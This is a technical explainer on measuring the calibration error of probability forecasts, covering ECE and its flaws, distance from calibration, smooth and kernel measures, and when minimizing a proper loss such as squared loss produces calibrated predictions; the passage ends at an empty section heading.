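# Distance from calibration: how to measure calibration error, and when training produces calibrated predictions

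## What is calibration error, and why is it hard to define?

A probability forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. When a calibrated weather service gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to meteorologists of the early 1900s, who proposed stating forecasts as probabilities and comparing them with observed frequencies. The question of calibration now also arises for medical risk scores and the confidence scores of neural networks.

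Everyone agrees on what perfect calibration is, but there is much less agreement on how to measure imperfect calibration. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022; STOC 2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed measuring it by the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), they studied when ordinary training produces calibrated predictions.

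Some notation first. A predictor is a function f that gives each input x (a day, a patient, an image) a probability f(x) that its yes-or-no label y is 1. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x) = v] = v.$$

In words, the label is 1 in a fraction v of the cases that receive the prediction v.

### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose west and east winds are equally common, and it rains on 55% of west-wind days and 5% of east-wind days. A forecaster who ignores the wind and says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of all days. A forecaster who says 55% on west-wind days and 5% on east-wind days is also perfectly calibrated. The two differ by 25 points on a west-wind day because the 30% is an average over all days, while the 55% is an average over west-wind days only. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in their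 survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that the constant forecast of the average and the true probabilities always both satisfy the definition.

People can take a calibrated forecast at face value when making decisions. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9, so anyone who believes the forecast should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, no other rule based on that forecast does better, and they prove the same for every decision problem. But two calibrated forecasts can still differ in value. Someone using the constant 30% forecast carries the umbrella every day, with an average loss of 0.07. Someone using the wind-based forecast leaves it at home on east-wind days, which reduces the average loss to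 0.045.

A forecaster can just as easily be accurate without being calibrated. If she says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one, each forecast is close to the truth, but she is miscalibrated because it rains on all of the 90% days rather than on 90% of them.

### The route from fairness

Calibration also holds only on average over the whole population. A disease-risk score can be calibrated over all patients but badly wrong for those with a particular medical history, if there are too few of them to affect the overall figure noticeably. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced a stronger condition, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many subgroups at once. They meant it as a fairness condition, but it has uses well beyond fairness, and it revived theoretical computer scientists' interest in calibration itself.

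Two of those four, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, belong to the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness. The Simons Foundation announced the collaboration in June 2020, with Reingold as director and the aim of giving the field firm mathematical foundations (*Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*). Itицially provided $2 million a year for 13 principal investigators over four years from January 2021, with a possible extension to seven, according to the foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*. By February 2024, research on multicalibration had extended beyond the collaboration, according to the foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. Parikshit Gopalan of Apple was an invited speaker at that meeting.

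The theory of distance from calibration developed alongside this programme but was not the Collaboration's own product. Of its four authors, Gopalan and Preetum Nakkiran were at Apple, Jarosław Błasiok was at Columbia and Lunjia Hu was at Stanford. The acknowledgements of both papers list the Collaboration as one of several supporters of Hu, alongside a National Science Foundation award and two Simons Investigator awards held by senior researchers. They also say that Hu did part of the work as an intern at Apple. Błasiok had a separate fellowship from the Simons Society of Fellows. The 2025 survey also credits the Collaboration with supporting part of Hu's postdoctoral work at Harvard.

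### Expected calibration error

The standard measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x)] - f(x)\,\Bigr|.$$

To compute it, we group the cases by prediction, find the gap between each prediction and the true frequency of label 1 in its group, and average the gaps over all cases. This measure has two serious flaws, even though it looks like the obvious way to relax the definition of perfect calibration. A tiny example from Błasiok and colleagues shows the first.

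A tiny change in a predictor's outputs can change its ECE a lot. For example, suppose two inputs, a and b, are equally likely, and the label is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. A predictor that outputs 0.49 on a and 0.51 on b has an ECE of 0.49, because each prediction is 0.49 away from the label. If both predictions move by 0.01, to 0.50, then all cases share one prediction, half of them have label 1, and the ECE is 0. Even when the predictions start only a billionth away from 0.50, the ECE is almost exactly 0.5, and it still drops to 0 when they merge.

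The large ECE has some justification here, because the outputs 0.49 and 0.51 separate a from b perfectly, and a user who knew this could replace them with 0 and 1. But the ECE depends on digits that don't matter in practice. Gopalan and Hu note that machine learning routinely discards the low-order bits of a prediction. A measure that jumps from 0 to nearly 0.5 when those bits change is hard to act on, because someone who finds a large ECE cannot tell whether the predictor is far from calibrated or whether a tiny change to its outputs would make it perfectly calibrated.

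In practice people use binned ECE. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, find the gap between the average prediction and the average label in each, and average the gaps, weighting each interval by its share of the cases. On the two-point example, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With 15 equal bins (a common default), the middle bin runs from about 0.467 to 0.533 and contains both predictions. The average prediction and the average label are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0. With 10 or 20 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two predictions, and the binned ECE is 0.49. The result alternates this way up to 49 bins. With 51 or more, no bin is wide enough to hold both predictions, so the binned ECE is always 0.49.

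Binning can hide large calibration errors outside toy examples too. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) showed in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any fixed set of bins, and any predictor whose outputs cover the range from 0 to 1 continuously and without repeats, some distribution of labels makes the binned error 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. The predictor is too high on half of each bin and too low on the other half, so the errors cancel. The binned error is never higher than the true error. Their experiments suggest that the effect matters on real data. For an image classifier tested on ImageNet, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice that.

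Using very many bins also fails, because the sample is finite. Once each bin holds a single case, the average label in it is just 0 or 1, and the estimate becomes the average of |y − f(x)|. For a fair coin and a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.5, that estimate is 0.5, although the true calibration error is 0. The estimate can therefore be too low with few bins and too high with many, and no number of bins is right for every predictor. Nixon and colleagues in 2019 and Minderer and colleagues in 2021 both found that changing the number of bins can change which of two models appears better calibrated.

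### Why no sample is large enough

The second flaw is in the ECE itself, not the bins. The formula uses the true frequency of label 1 at each exact prediction, but a predictor with continuous outputs may never give the same prediction twice. *V-ECE* (2026), an attempt at better estimates, starts from the same problem, that we observe only labels and not this conditional frequency.

Gopalan and Hu state that the sample needed to estimate ECE can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs, each with a different prediction f(x) between 0.4 and 0.6. In one case, the label is drawn anew each time an input x appears, and it is 1 with probability f(x), so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In another case, each input's label is drawn once with that same probability and then fixed. The true frequency of 1s at every prediction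 is then 0 or 1, and the ECE is just under 0.5. Data from the two cases can't be told apart until some input appears twice, which takes on the order of a million samples.

The problem is worse for continuous predictions, since the same prediction may never occur twice. Lee and colleagues consider tests that wrongly reject calibrated predictors at most 5% of the time. They prove that, in the worst case, any such test misses predictors with a calibration error of at least 0.1 about 95% of the time, at every sample size. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of predictors at random would do as well. This is because the true frequency, as a function of the prediction, can swing above and below the prediction too fast for a finite sample to reveal. Detection becomes possible if the frequency varies smoothly, and Lee and colleagues build an optimal test on that assumption, but smoothness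 is hard to verify on real data.

Their experiments also suggest that small differences in binned ECE mean little. They used several standard methods to adjust the confidence scores of a MobileNet-v2 network trained on small images. One adjusted version passed their test with a binned ECE of 1.76%, while another failed with a lower binned ECE of 1.69%.

### The Brier score measures something else

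An obvious alternative to ECE is a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the predictor states the true probability. The best known is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². Forecasters call its mean the Brier score. The Brier score changes smoothly with the predictions and is easy to estimate from a sample, so it has neither of the flaws above. It is also 0 only for a perfectly calibrated predictor.

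A perfectly calibrated forecast can still have a Brier score well above zero, because the score also counts the randomness of the outcome. For a fair coin, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, and no forecast can do better. A miscalibrated prediction can even get a better (lower) Brier score than a calibrated one. In the two-point example, the constant 0.50 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while the pair 0.49 and 0.51 is not perfectly calibrated but scores 0.49² = 0.2401.

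A standard decomposition, which Kumar and colleagues also cite, explains this. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term for how mixed the labels are among cases with the same prediction. The sum is 0.2401 + 0 for the pair and 0 + 0.25 for the constant. A proper loss is a good measure of a predictor's overall quality and is sensible to train on, but the total alone is not enough to determine the calibration error.

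### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

What was missing, according to Błasiok and colleagues, was any statement of what these measures were supposed to approximate. Their answer borrows from property testing, a branch of computer science that asks how far an object is from having some property. Write cal(D) for the set of all perfectly calibrated predictors under the distribution D of inputs and labels. The distance from calibration is

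$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \min_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{cal}(D)} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|,$$

the smallest average absolute change in the predictions that makes the predictor perfectly calibrated.

A calibrated predictor sorts the inputs into groups and gives each group its true frequency of label 1. In the two-point example, there are only two such predictors. Either a and b share a group and both get 0.50, or they are in separate groups and get 0 and 1. The predictor with outputs 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.01 away from the first and 0.49 away from the second, so its distance from calibration is 0.01.

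The 0.49 is the ECE again, and this is no coincidence. Take any predictor f and replace each prediction v with the true frequency among the cases that received v. The result is perfectly calibrated, and the average change is exactly ECE(f). In other words, ECE is the distance to one particular calibrated predictor, the one that keeps the original groups. The nearest one cannot be farther away than that, so

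$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) \le \mathrm{ECE}(f).$$

A small ECE therefore does prove that a predictor is close to calibrated. A large ECE proves nothing either way.

The distance from calibration also removes the jump. Suppose f and f′ differ by 0.01 on average, and let g be the calibrated predictor nearest to f′. Then f is at most 0.01 farther from g than f′ is, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.01 greater than that of f′. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two distances from calibration differ by at most 0.01. A function whose output changes by no more than its input is called 1-Lipschitz. Błasiok and colleagues show that the distance from calibration is the largest 1-Lipschitz measure that is 0 on every calibrated predictor. That is a fairly strong argument for treating it as the ground truth, if one accepts that small changes in the predictions should not matter.

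A user can lose a lot by trusting a predictor that is very close to calibrated. Suppose someone can take a sure payoff of 0.6, or guess the label and win 1 if the guess is right. Told 0.49 or 0.51, a trusting user takes the 0.6, because a guess seems to have only a 51% chance of being right. A user who knew which label goes with each prediction would guess and win 1 every time. The trusting user therefore loses 0.4, although the predictor is only 0.01 from calibrated. Gopalan and Hu discuss a measure based on such losses, and it tracks ECE rather than the distance from calibration. The distance measures only how much the predictions would have to change to become calibrated.

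The distance from calibration is hard to compute because the calibrated predictors do not form a smooth family that one could search step by step. There is at most one for each way of grouping the inputs, so there can be up to 5 for three inputs and up to 115,975 for ten. The distance also depends on the inputs themselves, because one has to know which of them a calibrated predictor could group together. ECE, binned ECE and the Brier score need only the predictions and their labels.

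## How closely can the distance from calibration be measured?

Most calibration measures use only the prediction and the label for each case. Błasiok and colleagues call this prediction-only access. A hospital that checks a risk score this way needs a column of scores and a column of outcomes, but no patient records. The distance from calibration also depends on the records, so two hospitals with identical columns can have risk scores at different distances from calibration. The columns therefore give only a range for the distance.

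The lower distance and the upper distance are the ends of that range, the smallest and largest distances from calibration among all combinations of inputs, labels and predictor that would produce the same columns.

The upper distance corresponds to the worst case, in which the records add nothing to the score. Patients with the same score are then interchangeable, so the only way to calibrate the score is post-processing, which replaces each value v with some other value κ(v):

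$$\overline{\mathrm{dCE}}(f) = \min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - \kappa(f(x))|,$$

where κ ranges over the functions that make the result perfectly calibrated. Post-processing can merge groups of patients but can never split one. ECE is the cost of one particular choice of κ, so the upper distance is never larger than ECE.

The lower distance corresponds to the best case, in which the records could be used to split patients with the same score in any way, even into those who fell ill and those who didn't. Each case with prediction v and label y gets a new prediction u, which may depend on v, y and chance. The lower distance is the smallest average of |u − v| for which the new predictions are perfectly calibrated.

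### Two worlds with the same data

An example from Błasiok and colleagues shows how much the inputs can matter. It has four inputs and two possible worlds, here called mixed and uniform, with the same predictor in both.

| Input | Share of cases | Prediction | True frequency of label 1, mixed world | True frequency of label 1, uniform world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
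| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In both worlds, half of the cases get the prediction 0.6, and 40% of those have label 1. The other half get 0.4, and 60% of those have label 1. The two columns have the same distribution, and the ECE is 0.2 in both.

In the mixed world, swapping the predictions of A and D makes the predictor perfectly calibrated. A now gets 0.4 and D gets 0.6, so the inputs with prediction 0.4 are A and C, and their combined frequency of label 1 is (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. By symmetry, B and D have a combined frequency of 0.6. The new predictor differs from the old one by 0.2 on a fifth of the cases, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.04.

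No repair that small exists in the uniform world. Any group of inputs that a calibrated predictor might form contains a share a of all cases from predictions of 0.4 and a share b from predictions of 0.6. Moving every prediction in the group to the group's true frequency adds 0.2(a² + b²)/(a + b) to the average change across all cases. The average change within the group is smallest when a = b, where it equals 0.1. The best repair is therefore to predict 0.5 for everything, and the distance from calibration is exactly 0.1.

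The ratio of 2.5 grows as the predictions approach 0.5. In the general version, A and D each have a share α of the cases, B and C each have a share ½ − α, and the predictions are ½ ± α. The distance is then at most 4α² in the mixed world and exactly α in the uniform one. (Błasiok and colleagues print 2α² for the mixed world, but the shares they state give a change of 2α on a fraction 2α of the cases. The error doesn't affect their argument.) With α = 0.001, the distances are at most 0.000004 and exactly 0.001. They differ by a factor of at least 250, and no amount of prediction-label data can reveal the difference.

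Any measure with prediction-only access gives both worlds the same value. At best, then, it can pin down the distance from calibration to within a square: a distance of d in one world may be a distance of around √d in another. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that things never get worse than that. For every predictor,

$$\underline{\mathrm{dCE}}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{dCE}(f) \;\le\; \overline{\mathrm{dCE}}(f) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\underline{\mathrm{dCE}}(f)},$$

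where the underlined term is the lower distance. For the data in the table, the upper distance is 0.1 and the lower distance is about 0.033. To reach the lower value, move a sixth of all cases, all with label 1, from 0.4 to 0.5, and another sixth, all with label 0, from 0.6 to 0.5. What stays behind is calibrated, and so is the new group at 0.5.

### What counts as a good measure

If a quadratic approximation is the best one can hope for, it makes sense to ask which measures achieve it. Błasiok and colleagues call a measure μ consistent if there are positive constants a, b, c and s such that, for every predictor and every distribution,

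$$b\cdot \mathrm{dCE}(f)^{s} \;\le\; \mu(f) \;\le\; a\cdot \mathrm{dCE}(f)^{c}.$$

The right-hand inequality means that a predictor close to calibrated gets a small value. ECE violates it, as the two-point example showed, and so does the Brier score. The left-hand inequality means that a predictor far from calibrated gets a large value. Binned ECE with fixed bins violates it because errors can cancel inside a bin. The four-point example shows that s must be at least 2c, so the ideal is s = 2c.

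If we measure changes by their root mean square, or with any other fixed power, instead of by their average absolute size, the exponents change but the same measures remain consistent.

### Smooth calibration error

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced smooth calibration error in 2008, under the name weak calibration, for work on forecasting and game theory. It is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[w(f(x))\,(y - f(x))\bigr],$$

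where w ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. One can think of w as a bettor who sees the prediction and bets on whether it is too low or too high. If w could be any function with values in that range, the maximum would be the ECE. The Lipschitz condition stops the bettor from betting heavily one way at 0.4999 and heavily the other way at 0.5001.

In the four-point example, half the predictions are 0.4, which is too low by 0.2, and the other half are 0.6, which is too high by 0.2. The bettor's average gain is therefore 0.1 × (w(0.4) − w(0.6)). Since w can change by at most 0.2 between the two predictions, the smooth calibration error is 0.02, a tenth of the ECE.

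The main theorem about this measure ties it to the lower distance:

$$\tfrac12\,\underline{\mathrm{dCE}}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{smCE}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\underline{\mathrm{dCE}}(f).$$

Błasiok and colleagues used linear programming duality to prove that a cautious bettor's gains match the size of a repair. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a more visual explanation. It represents the data as piles of earth on two parallel lines, one for cases with label 0 and one for cases with label 1, with each case positioned at its prediction. The data are calibrated if, at every position p, a fraction p of the earth there lies on the label-1 line. Moving earth along a line takes work equal to its mass times the distance. Moving it to the other line, which changes its label, takes work equal to its mass. The earth mover's distance to calibration is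 the least total work needed to reach a calibrated arrangement.

This minimum equals the lower distance exactly, even though the lower distance does not allow label changes, because changing labels never gives a smaller total than moving predictions alone. Suppose all predictions are 0.5 but only 30% of cases have label 1. Changing the labels of 20% of all cases from 0 to 1 would calibrate the predictions, with a total change of 0.2. Moving the predictions for 40% of all cases, all with label 0, from 0.5 to 0 would also calibrate them. The cases remaining at 0.5 would be split equally between the two labels, and the total change would again be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

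The link to smooth error is easy to prove because labels can be changed. If we keep every prediction and redraw each label so that it is 1 with the predicted probability, the new data are calibrated. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the earth mover's distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between the averages of a 1-Lipschitz function over them. For the original and redrawn data, that difference is the gain of a bettor who obeys a slightly looser Lipschitz condition, and it is at most twice the smooth error. In the other direction, no bettor gains anything on calibrated data, and changing the data by an earth mover's distance of d raises the gain by at most 2d.

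Smooth error estimates the lower distance closely, but it gives a much weaker guarantee about the distance itself. If the smooth error is 0.02, the lower distance is between 0.01 and 0.04, and the general inequality allows a true distance of up to 4√0.04 = 0.8. The factor of 4 may be larger than necessary, but the four-point example shows that it can't be reduced below ½.

### Adding the bin width

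People who already use binned ECE can get a guarantee with one addition. For any set of bins,

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) \;\le\; \text{binned ECE} + \text{average bin width},$$

where the average gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases. To see why, replace every prediction in a bin with the average label in that bin, which makes the predictor perfectly calibrated. Do this in two steps. Moving each prediction to the average prediction in its bin changes it by no more than the width of the bin. Moving from there to the average label adds, over all bins, exactly the binned ECE.

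With ten bins of width 0.1 and a binned ECE of 0.02, the distance from calibration is at most 0.12. The bin width contributes 0.1 of that bound, and the binned ECE alone would give no bound. If 50 bins gave a binned ECE of 0.03, the bound would fall to 0.05, so the finer bins would be better evidence of calibration even though their binned ECE is higher. However, a small sample limits how fine the bins can be.

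Interval calibration error is the smallest value of this sum over all ways of dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. It is at least the upper distance and at most 4√(lower distance), so it is consistent and gives the best possible quadratic approximation. In the four-point example it is 0.2.

The proof of the second bound shifts the bins at random. Suppose the bins have width ε and some calibrated repair moves predictions by d on average. Because the boundaries are in random positions, a prediction v and its repaired version u land in different bins with probability at most |u − v|/ε. When they share a bin, they add little to the binned ECE, because the repaired predictions have no calibration error. The expected binned ECE is therefore at most d + 2d/ε. Adding the bin width ε and choosing ε = √(2d) gives a total of about 2.8√d + d, which is below 4√d.

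In practice, Błasiok and colleagues suggest trying interval widths of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, each with random shifts, and taking the smallest sum. Estimating this version to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases. But interval calibration error, like ECE, can jump when the predictions change slightly.

### Kernels

Kernel calibration error compares cases in pairs. For each of n cases, write vᵢ for the prediction, yᵢ for the label and rᵢ = yᵢ − vᵢ for the error. The square of the measure is then

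$$\mathrm{kCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(v_i, v_j)\, r_i\, r_j,$$

where the kernel K is close to 1 for similar predictions and falls as they move apart. A pair adds to the total when both predictions err in the same direction and subtracts from it when they err in opposite directions. Aviral Kumar, Sunita Sarawagi and Ujjwal Jain proposed the measure in 2018 as a penalty to use while training neural networks, because it is differentiable and ECE is not. They left the choice of kernel open.

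The measure is consistent if the kernel is the Laplace kernel, exp(−|u − v|), but not if it is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(u − v)²). With the Laplace kernel, the measure is at least a third of the smooth error and at most a constant times the square root of the lower distance. For the Gaussian kernel, Błasiok and colleagues construct data whose smooth error is at least a fixed power of ε while the kernel error is at most on the order of exp(−1/ε), which shrinks far faster as ε approaches 0. The Gaussian kernel is so smooth that errors alternating in sign along the scale of predictions cancel almost completely.

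Even the Laplace version has a looser guarantee than the interval or smooth error. Its two bounds correspond to s = 2 and c = ½, so the exponents differ by a factor of 4 instead of the ideal 2. Błasiok and colleagues still recommend it, alongside interval calibration error, because it is simple to compute. The exact formula uses all n² pairs, but averaging over 10n random pairs approximates its square well in linear time.

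A later measure, Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE (2023), keeps the form of ECE but replaces the bins with a Gaussian-weighted average of the errors at nearby predictions. The method sets the width of the average automatically, using the width that equals the resulting smoothed error. This choice of width makes SmoothECE consistent, unlike the fixed-width Gaussian kernel discussed above.

Błasiok and colleagues compared their measures on artificial data. They started with perfectly calibrated predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, then pushed them towards the extremes (overconfidence) or towards 0.5 (underconfidence). For overconfident predictions, all the measures rose and fell together. For moderately underconfident ones, interval calibration error and binned ECE with 20 bins were much higher than the smooth and kernel errors. As underconfidence becomes extreme, every prediction approaches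 0.5. Half the labels are 1, so the distance from calibration approaches 0, and so do the consistent measures. Binned ECE stays near 0.25 because a bin boundary at 0.5 separates the predictions just below it from those just above.

### The cost of computing them

Smooth calibration error is defined using infinitely many functions w, but only their values at the observed predictions v₁, …, vₙ matter. If zᵢ denotes w(vᵢ), the task is to maximize the average of (yᵢ − vᵢ)zᵢ, with each zᵢ between −1 and 1 and no two of them further apart than the corresponding predictions. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Once the predictions are sorted, only neighbours need to be compared, so the number of constraints grows only in proportion to n.

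About 1/ε² cases are enough to estimate smooth error to within ε, however many different predictions there are, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 cases. The same number is enough for the lower distance, which can be computed with a linear program. For ECE, no sample size guarantees a given accuracy regardless of how many different predictions there are.

The upper distance is harder to measure. Gopalan and colleagues proved that improving on the quadratic approximation requires a sample that grows at least with the square root of the number of distinct predictions. They take worlds like those in the table and shift each input's prediction by a tiny random amount. Every prediction now identifies its input, so post-processing can calibrate the predictions with small changes in the mixed world but not in the uniform one. But nobody can tell which world the data come from until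 some prediction appears twice.

### When the inputs are visible

Someone who tests an image classifier usually has the images, so they aren't limited to prediction-only access. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, showed that seeing the inputs helps less than one might expect.

Computing the distance from calibration exactly is NP-hard even when the distribution of inputs and labels is fully known, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a target. In the four-point example, the lower distance came from moving exactly a sixth of the cases from each side. But a real input can't be split, and different inputs can make up different shares of the cases. Qiao chooses these shares so that the smallest change that calibrates the predictions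 requires moving a set of inputs with one exact total share, which is possible only if some of the numbers add up to the target.

If all inputs are equally likely and each input's label is fixed, Qiao's algorithm finds the exact distance in time proportional to the fourth power of the number of inputs. If either condition is dropped, finding the exact distance is NP-hard in the worst case. The distance can still be approximated to within a fixed error ε in polynomial time, but the exponent grows like 1/ε, so high accuracy quickly becomes impractical.

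The number of possible inputs also matters when the distance is estimated from a sample. With N possible inputs, estimating it to within ε takes at least on the order of √N/ε cases, and N/ε² are always enough. In Qiao's construction, a quarter of the cases get the prediction ⅓ and another quarter get ⅔, though the true frequency for both is ½. The remaining half are spread over a huge number of inputs, all with prediction ½. If each of those inputs gets a new random label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, every time it appears, a calibrated predictor must predict ½ for every input, so the distance is 1/12. If each input's label is instead chosen at random once and then fixed, a calibrated predictor can move some of the inputs with label 0 to ⅓ and some with label 1 to ⅔ to balance the errors there, which reduces the distance to about 1/24. Samples from the two cases look the same until an input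 repeats, which rarely happens in a test set of photographs.

Overestimates of the distance are easier to rule out than underestimates. Around 1/ε³ cases, regardless of N, are enough to make it unlikely that the distance computed on the sample exceeds the true distance by more than ε. A large value on a big sample is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a small value may be an underestimate. The computation is similarly asymmetric. A nearby calibrated predictor proves that the distance is small, but Qiao's results imply that there is no comparably short proof that a distance is large unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

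In another version of the problem, a forecaster predicts T outcomes one at a time, and an adversary may choose each outcome to make the predictions fail. Qiao reports that the best achievable distance from calibration then shrinks at a rate between 1/√T and 1/T^(2/3), and that a simple deterministic method attains 1/√T. According to Gopalan and Hu, no method can attain 1/√T for ECE. The classic guarantee for ECE is 1/T^(1/3).

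## When does minimizing a proper loss yield calibration?

Most classifiers are trained to minimize a proper loss rather than calibration error. The loss is usually the squared loss or the cross-entropy, which is −y ln v − (1 − y) ln(1 − v) for a prediction v and a label y. If training could search all possible predictors, minimizing either loss would yield the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Many people conclude from this that training on a proper loss gives calibrated output in general. An older version of *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gave that reason for expecting calibrated predictions from logistic regression.

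But in practice, training searches a limited family of predictors. If that family doesn't include the true probabilities, the predictor in it with the lowest loss may be miscalibrated.

### A logistic regression that misses

With a single input number x, logistic regression predicts σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function and training sets a and b. Błasiok and colleagues apply it to two equally common classes. Inputs with label 0 are spread evenly over [−3, 1], and inputs with label 1 over [−1, 3]. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

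No sigmoid has that shape. The best fit is roughly σ(1.45x), which predicts 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and 83% at x = 1.1, where every label is 1. Its ECE is about 0.12.

The family contains a perfectly calibrated predictor, the constant 0.5 (a = b = 0). But its cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best fit, so minimizing the loss does not select it.

Błasiok and colleagues call the failure severe, and it is when measured by ECE. But the smooth calibration error comes to only about 0.012, because the errors change sign over short stretches of the prediction scale and mostly cancel in that measure.

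The current scikit-learn page makes a weaker claim, that logistic regression is more likely to be calibrated, and its example uses data that match the linear model.

### The exact condition

In this example, a simple post-processing step makes the best fit perfectly calibrated and lowers its cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.35. The step replaces every prediction below 0.19 with 0, every prediction above 0.81 with 1, and everything in between with 0.5.

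The same thing happens in general. Call a proper loss strictly proper if the true probability is the only prediction that minimizes its expected value, as with squared loss and cross-entropy. Then a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every post-processing function κ,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))].$$

If f is calibrated, a fraction v of the cases that receive prediction v have label 1, so v is already the best single prediction for them and changing it can't lower the loss. If f is not calibrated, replacing each v with the true frequency of label 1 among the cases that receive it lowers the loss wherever the two differ. Gopalan and colleagues credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with the 1998 version for squared loss.

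This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, since even always forecasting the average satisfies it. The condition also differs from having zero gradient, the usual test that optimization has finished. The logistic fit has zero gradient in a and b and is the global minimum of its family, but it doesn't satisfy the condition.

Decision trees meet the condition almost automatically. A tree sorts the inputs into leaves and gives each leaf a prediction, so any post-processing only changes the leaves' predictions and yields another tree of the same shape. If no change to these predictions can lower the tree's loss, the tree is calibrated.

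### The post-processing gap

A neural network can't easily perform arbitrary post-processing, which may require a function with jumps everywhere. Allowing it also brings back the problem with ECE, because in the two-point example from the first section, post-processing can reduce the squared loss of an almost calibrated predictor to zero.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle changes. Let K be the set of functions κ from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose change to the prediction, κ(v) − v, is 1-Lipschitz. The post-processing gap is the most that such a function can take off the expected squared loss:

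$$\mathrm{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] - \inf_{\kappa \in K} \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2\bigr].$$

Their main theorem ties it to the smooth calibration error:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

The proof is short. Write η(v) for the change κ(v) − v. Expanding the square shows that post-processing lowers the expected loss by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(f(x))^2\bigr].$$

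The upper bound holds because η is a 1-Lipschitz function with values between −1 and 1, which makes it one of the bets that define the smooth error. The first term is therefore at most 2 smCE(f), and the second is never positive.

For the lower bound, let w be any permitted bet with a positive gain β = E[(y − f(x)) w(f(x))]. Adding βw(f(x)) to each prediction f(x) makes the first term 2β². The second term is at most β² because |w| ≤ 1, so the loss falls by at least β². If a changed prediction lands outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to both possible labels and keeps the change 1-Lipschitz. Choosing bets whose gains approach the smooth error completes the proof.

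As a check, suppose the forecast is always 0.7 for an event that happens half the time. The bettor gains 0.2 on average by always betting that the forecast is too high, so the smooth error is 0.2. The average squared loss is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. Changing the forecast to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.25, and the gap of 0.04 is the square of the smooth error.

The two-point example is near the other end. Its smooth error is 0.0049. A 1-Lipschitz change can at most double the distance between the two predictions, moving them to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the loss from 0.2401 to 0.2304. The gap of 0.0097 is just under twice the smooth error.

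Because of the square, guaranteeing a smooth error of at most 0.01 requires knowing that no gentle post-processing could improve the squared loss by more than 0.0001, a difference few people tuning a model would notice.

The theorem is also specific to the squared loss. For every ε > 0, Gopalan and colleagues construct predictions with smooth error at most ε, together with a bounded proper loss, such that the average loss is 1 but some post-processing would reduce it to 0. Such losses jump at a threshold, and a tiny error in the prediction can put a user on the wrong side of it. Adding random noise to the predictions before using them smooths out these jumps. With noise of size about √smCE, the excess loss compared with nearby calibrated predictors is at most on the order of √smCE.

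### Cross-entropy needs the logit

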